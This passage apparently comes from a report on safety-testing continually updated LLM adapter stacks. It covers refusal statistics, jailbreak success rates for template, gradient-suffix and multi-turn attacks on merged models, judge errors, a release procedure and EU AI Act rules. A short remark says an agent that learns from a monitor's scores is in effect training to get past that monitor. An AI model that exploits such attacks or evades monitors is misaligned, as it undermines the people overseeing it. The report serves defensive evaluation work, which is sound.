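or about 5 points. So the operator in the first example could lose 5% with every update and never see a clear fall from one version to the next. Larger tests help slowly. Cutting the margin to 2 points takes about 1,400 requests for each version, and cutting it to 1 point takes about 5,700.

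Giving both versions the same requests is an easier improvement. Some requests are harder to refuse than others, and comparing the two versions' answers to each request removes that source of variation. Suppose that, out of 200 requests, the new version complies with ten that the released model refused and refuses two that the released model answered. Refusal has fallen by eight requests, or 4 percentage points. If the update made no overall difference, each of the twelve changes would be equally likely to go either way, and a split at least as uneven as ten to two would happen only about 4% of the time, so the fall is probably real. With different requests for each version, the margin of error would have been almost 6 points, and the same fall could easily have been chance.

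Testing two models on the same requests doesn't make a very small test conclusive. Ma, Shi and colleagues attacked two repaired models with the same 50 harmful requests and succeeded 36% of the time on one and 24% on the other. Twelve requests worked only on the first model and six only on the second. If the two models were equally vulnerable, chance would still produce a split at least that uneven about a quarter of the time, so the 12-point difference doesn't establish that the second model was safer.

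A sensible rule is to release a version only if the worst plausible fall is within the allowance. In the example with 200 paired requests, the true fall could be anywhere from under 1 point to over 7, so the test hasn't shown that this version is within an allowance of 5 points. The more obvious rule, which is to release unless the fall is statistically significant, makes a version easier to pass when the test is small, because a small test rarely finds a significant fall.

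If the requests used to test every update leak into training, the stack may learn to refuse those requests and little else. An operator who also rehearses safety examples therefore has to keep them separate from the test requests. The operator should also reserve some test requests for occasional use.

### Fixed requests and adaptive attacks

A stack can refuse every harmful request on a fixed list and still comply when somebody rewords them. Ma, Shi and colleagues merged a maths adapter into several released models and tested each merged model twice. They first gave it plain harmful requests. Then they put each request into six public templates, which are standard misleading framings, and kept the answer that looked least like a refusal.

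| Model with maths adapter | Attack success, plain requests | Attack success, templates |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 2% | 60% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | about 8% | 22–24% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | about 10% | 66–76% |
| Phi-4-mini | 14% | 14% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 14% | 70% |

A model's score on plain requests (first column) is almost useless for predicting its score on templates (second column). Gemma looked safest by a wide margin on plain requests, but templates succeeded against it 60% of the time. Phi-4-mini and Qwen2.5-14B had the same score on plain requests but very different scores on templates. The template results come from only 50 requests per model, but these gaps are far larger than the margin of error.

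Merging caused little of this weakness. Even without an adapter, attack templates worked on Qwen2.5-7B 76% of the time and on Gemma 64% of the time. On Qwen2.5-14B, the rate rose from 54% to 70% after merging, which is eight more requests out of 50. An operator who only compares each version with the released model would correctly conclude that the adapter did little further harm, but would pass an agent that is still easy to attack. The operator therefore needs to limit both the attack success rate itself and how much it may change.

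Merging models can also create the weakness. When Ma, Shi and colleagues merged an uncensored version into Phi-4-mini, the success rate of template attacks rose from 16% to 72%, and that of plain requests rose from 12% to 42%. Testing with plain requests alone would have revealed the problem but understated it.

Which models look weak also depends on the kind of attack. Gradient search, which uses the model's own gradients to find an adversarial suffix, succeeded at most 4% of the time on Gemma and about 30% of the time on Phi-4-mini, whereas templates succeeded more often on Gemma. A multi-turn attack, which leads up to the harmful request over a conversation, succeeded on only 14% of requests to the uncensored Qwen2.5-7B merge, although the model complied with 52% of the same requests when asked directly. A low success rate may just mean that the attack was poor. It is therefore safest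 for an operator to try several kinds of attack, always include plain requests, and judge the stack by the highest success rate.

Gradient search takes far more compute than templates. Templates need six answers per request, while the gradient search tried 128 candidate strings at each of 100 steps, or 12,800 per request. Running the search for 500 steps raised attack success on the Qwen2.5-7B maths merge to 40% but left Llama-3.1 at 12%. In a check of the templates on one merge, two of the six succeeded 74% and 62% of the time, and the rest between 6% and 14%. An operator could reasonably run templates on every update and save gradient search for a weekly or monthly check. Because the templates are a fixed list, they also need replacing now and then.

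### Errors by the judge

All of these rates depend on a judge, and an adapter can change how accurate the judge is. Heimann and Jacob used a language model from outside the tested model's family as the judge because searching for refusal phrases undercounts refusals in fine-tuned models. The size of the error depends on a model's writing style, which a new adapter often changes.

Suppose the released model and the new version both actually refuse 90% of harmful requests. A phrase search recognises 98% of the released model's refusals, which use stock wording, but only 85% of the new version's. The measured refusal rates are therefore 88% and 77%, and the operator rejects a harmless adapter. The search can also make an unsafe adapter look safe, because a model may open with a stock refusal and then answer the question anyway.

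Judge models make mistakes as well. Ma, Shi and colleagues labelled 100 answers by hand and measured how well two judge models agreed with them using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The HarmBench classifier scored 0.78 and Llama Guard 0.42. The rule used throughout their study, which counts an answer as harmful only if both judges do, scored 0.66. Adding Llama Guard therefore seems to have made the labels less like a person's, though 100 answers are too few to be sure. Llama Guard's attack success rates were also 10 to 40 points higher than the combined rule's, so changing the judge while a stack is growing could easily shift the measured rate more than any adapter does.

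An operator should keep the same judge for as long as possible and save every answer. If the judge has to change, the new one can rescore the released model's saved answers so that later versions can still be compared with it. A person should also read a sample of answers from each version, especially those where the verdict differs from the released model's. Reading a hundred answers at a minute each takes less than two hours.

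### A release procedure for each adapter

These measurements fit into a procedure that an operator could repeat for every new adapter:

1. Check its origin. The configuration file should name the exact model that will receive it, and the operator should know who trained it and on what data.
2. In a merged or switched stack, test the adapter alone on the released model, using both harmful and harmless requests.
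3. Add it to the current stack and repeat the test, this time with attacks. In a switched stack, cover every combination that the router is allowed to use.
4. Test the whole agent on harmful and harmless tasks, with the tools, notes and skills it will have at work.
5. Release the new version to a small share of users first.
6. Keep everything needed to go back, and decide beforehand what result will trigger it.

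The evidence for the individual steps is uneven, and nobody seems to have tested the whole procedure on a growing stack. The origin check takes the least effort, since it mostly means reading a file, and Aharon and colleagues' audit showed that it can catch an adapter that badly damages a merge. But an operator can learn little from it about what an adapter was intended to do. Inspecting the weights doesn't solve this problem. Ma, Shi and colleagues found that five public "uncensored" versions of Qwen2.5-7B each complied with 42% to 68% of harmful requests, yet two of them looked no different from an ordinary maths adapter on their weight-based test.

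Testing an adapter within the stack is the best-supported check, because the same adapter can raise or lower attack success depending on what came before it. Testing an adapter alone is still useful for rejecting a bad one early and for finding out later which adapter caused a problem. It doesn't suit a sequential stack, where later adapters aren't meant to work alone.

The operator also has to test the exact adapter file it will deploy. Heimann and Jacob trained each version of their maths adapter five times, and the refusal rate varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, depending on how they weighted the training error. The choice of training data had a larger effect. With the same settings, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refused 97.8% of harmful requests after training on maths and 49.6% after training on general instructions. A test as large as theirs needs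 770 answers for each version, which is practical even for hourly updates if the judging is automatic.

Agent tests take more work to run than chat tests because each task has many steps and needs a simulated workplace that the operator can reset. There is good evidence that they are necessary, since agents carry out requests that the same model refuses in chat, but much less evidence about which tests predict behaviour in deployment. The operator should record refusals and completed tasks separately, so that an agent that has become more skilled isn't mistaken for one that refuses less often.

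Memory also makes an agent harder to test. An agent that has worked for months has a long record of causally linked events, and Subramani and Arike doubt that anyone can simulate such a record convincingly before release. Operators can instead test a sealed-off copy of the working agent with its real notes. They must then keep the copy's results out of the agent's training data. Subramani and Arike warn that an agent that learns from a monitor's scores is in effect training to get past the monitor.

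Trajectory's new versions already go to part of the live traffic first, but staged release is a poor test of refusal because harmful requests are rare. Suppose an agent gets a million requests a day, 5% go to the new version, and one in 10,000 is harmful. The new version will get five harmful requests a day, so it will take 40 days to get 200. A company that updates every few hours will have replaced it long before then. Staged release can limit how many people a bad version reaches, but operators need deliberate tests to check refusal.

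Rollback needs little storage if the operator saves each adapter instead of a full copy of the model. A full copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so saving one every hour would fill about 120 terabytes in a year. A rank-16 adapter for four matrices in each of 32 layers takes about 34 megabytes, so a year of hourly adapters would fill about 300 gigabytes. The operator should be able to reproduce any earlier version by adding the adapters saved up to that point to the released model, in their original order and with the same number format. The operator should test this before an emergency and also save the agent's notes and skills at each version.

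### Rules on systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act directly addresses systems that keep learning after sale, but only if they count as high-risk. That category includes AI for recruitment, education and critical infrastructure, so an ordinary coding assistant would usually fall outside it. The provider of a high-risk system must first carry out a conformity assessment to show that the system meets the Act's requirements in areas such as risk management, human oversight, accuracy and robustness.

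A later "substantial modification" requires a new assessment. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the definition as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 43*, changes to a system that continues to learn don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment. According to the Commission's page, a 2026 law, the Digital Omnibus, has amended this article and the page still shows the older wording, so an operator should check the current version.

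Using the exception for an adapter stack would presumably mean writing down the limits before adding the first adapter: which tasks the agent may learn, from what kind of data, how many adapters it may carry and how much each safety measure may change. The European Commission's *Recital 128* describes the permitted learning as "automatically adapting how functions are carried out". An adapter that makes a recruitment tool better at ranking applications fits that description much more easily than one that teaches it to assess video interviews.

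CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from a research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, discusses similar cases. It says that adding video analysis or using the tool for internal promotions would probably be a substantial modification if the first assessment did not anticipate it. Periodic retraining on the last twelve months of applications is harder to classify because it may change how accurate the tool is for different groups of applicants. CERRE says that even planned learning must stay within the limits of the original risk assessment. This is a reason to compare each version with the assessed one, since twenty small changes could together exceed those limits even if no single change did.

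Another of CERRE's cases resembles a stack in which every adapter passes its own test. A hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors, and one vendor updates a system that scores patients' surgical risk. The update follows a plan declared in advance and makes the scores more accurate. But a second, unchanged system uses those scores to decide when to raise an alarm after surgery, and it may now work less well. CERRE asks how "substantial modification" should apply when the risk comes from the combination of systems, and leaves the question to future guidance.

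When a modified product is reassessed, the EU's general guide to product rules, which CERRE takes as a model, lets the company skip tests on aspects that the modification did not affect. It is hard to know which aspects a weight update leaves unaffected, since even a Python adapter can weaken refusal.

A customer that substantially modifies a vendor's high-risk system becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties. This could happen to a company that trains its own adapters on a recruitment agent it bought. The rules fit general-purpose agents less well because these agents usually have no first assessment to compare with. CERRE notes that the Act is poorly suited to an agent that drifts into high-risk work through its own actions rather than by anyone's choice.

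Staged release may also fall outside the Act's exemption for research and testing before a product goes on the market, because the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions. High-risk systems have a regulated route for such tests, but CERRE finds no equivalent for general-purpose models. CERRE also considers it unclear how far the common practice of sending some users to an updated version counts as real-world testing.

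Most of these duties don't apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* gives 27 July as the date the Omnibus took effect. The law firm CMS gives the new dates for the duties as 2 December 2027 for standalone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. Modulos, which sells AI governance software, writes that systems already on the market by then stay exempt until their design changes significantly, although those used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. An adapter that adds a new function might well end the exemption.

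For medical devices that keep learning, it also isn't clear how the AI Act's exception fits with the separate device rules, according to Hogan Lovells' *Conformity assessment of continuously learning AI-based medical devices in the EU*. The Commission was still preparing its guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026, so an operator planning a stack for high-risk work can't yet know exactly how detailed the advance plan has to be.
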